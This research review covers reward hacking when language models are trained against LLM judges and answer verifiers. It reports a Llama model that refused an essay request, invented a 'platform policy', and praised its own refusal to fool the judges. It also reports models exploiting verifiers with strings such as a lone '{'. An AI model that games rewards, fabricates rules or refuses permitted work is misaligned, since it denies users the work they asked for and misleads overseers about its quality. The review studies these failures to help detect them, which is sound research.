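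Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got almost perfect scores from those judges, but their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Neither larger judges nor a penalty on moving away from the starting model prevented the collapse, though larger judges delayed it.

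Models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving their gold scores, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps, so by the study's own measure the judges had worked. The team then read the outputs of a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised its refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9. All 100 outputs the team inspected used this strategy.

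The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because the team had seen similar ones in preliminary tests. The team added rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the benchmark's creative-writing questions, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

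The small judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of what happened in training. The table gives agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with a rubric for each question | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
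| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse, and two judges whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results. The judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning probably also picked up its weaknesses, so the same trick exploited both. In the other runs, the models seem to have found flaws that the gold judge didn't share, so its score could reveal them.

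The losses used to train the judges don't explain the difference. Models gamed both the non-reasoning judges, which were fine-tuned with cross-entropy, and the judges trained only by reinforcement learning, which were rewarded for scoring close to the gold score.

### A calibrated judge that showed no gaming

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a better outcome from November 2026. Their judge estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps with this probability as its reward, and checked all 25,600 of its training answers against the answer key.

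The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout, so the model didn't learn to get more reward than its accuracy justified. The judge's calibration error on these answers was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same underlying model's ordinary token probabilities and was calibrated the same way, had an error of 0.141.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on held-out problems |
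|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key. But the experiment doesn't show that better calibration prevents gaming, because the less well calibrated judge wasn't gamed either. Its average reward also stayed below the true accuracy, and the difference in accuracy between the two resulting models could have been due to chance.

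The conditions were also mild. Agnihotri and Kapoor built the judge themselves, tested it with one small model and one random seed, and stopped after 100 steps. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the steep rise came only after 700 or more steps. Mathematics leaves less room for persuasion than an essay does, because the judge's question has a definite answer.

The judge was less well calibrated on difficult problems. When the team trained only on problems the model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers it accepted still stayed at 9% to 10% over 50 steps, so its overconfidence didn't lead to growing exploitation.

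### Whether fewer errors predict resistance

A fixed test set may not reveal a flaw that an optimiser later exploits. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small automatic verifier for mathematics answers on labelled examples. On a set of difficult cases, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. A model trained with the fine-tuned verifier learned to exploit it, while one trained with the original did not. The best model from the run with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the best model from the run with the original. The fine-tuned verifier also used a different prompt, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause.

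Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared the same two verifiers, starting each pair of runs from an identical model. The fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and the original 93.3%. Yet on hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63% of problems, and the original did so for 13%.

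Ordinary test answers almost never include such strings. Of 174,760 answers from the untrained model, only 19 matched any of the 14 types of trick that Lyu and colleagues studied. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such strings, in which case its error count can't reflect how the verifier treats them.

Lyu and colleagues found that a simple product predicts which trick a model will exploit first. If a model writes $N$ answers per training step, uses a trick in a share $p$ of them, and the judge accepts the trick with probability $a$, the trick earns

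$$N \times p \times a$$

rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns fewer than one, so the model should exploit the first trick first.

In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the trick with the highest product. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The judges' overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, but this comparison covered only four judges. The experiments used one small model, and the team had to add the tricks to its training data because they rarely occurred naturally. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

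There is also evidence that accuracy helps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with two judges that checked answers against a list of criteria. The stronger judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria, and the weaker one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had started to mark as met, and measured what share the whole panel rejected.

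| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of size.

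These findings are compatible with the more accurate verifier's failures. The weaker judge in the rubric study often made mistakes on ordinary answers, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A labelled test set reveals mistakes like these, and a model can easily exploit them because it already writes such answers. A large gap in error count is therefore a useful warning, but a gap of a few points is much less informative because the most important flaws may be in answers that nobody has written yet.

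Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward the wrong thing. With the stronger judge, graders that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but graders without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded including information. Counting errors against the rubric's criteria would not reveal this.

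A developer can get a more relevant error count by having people label new outputs from the model as it trains, especially the ones that score highest. Finding a trick can take few labels once it has spread. If a tenth of the outputs use it, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Fixing the flaw that the trick exploits may be harder. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a model's first trick, the model found another only 10 to 20 steps later than it had found the first.
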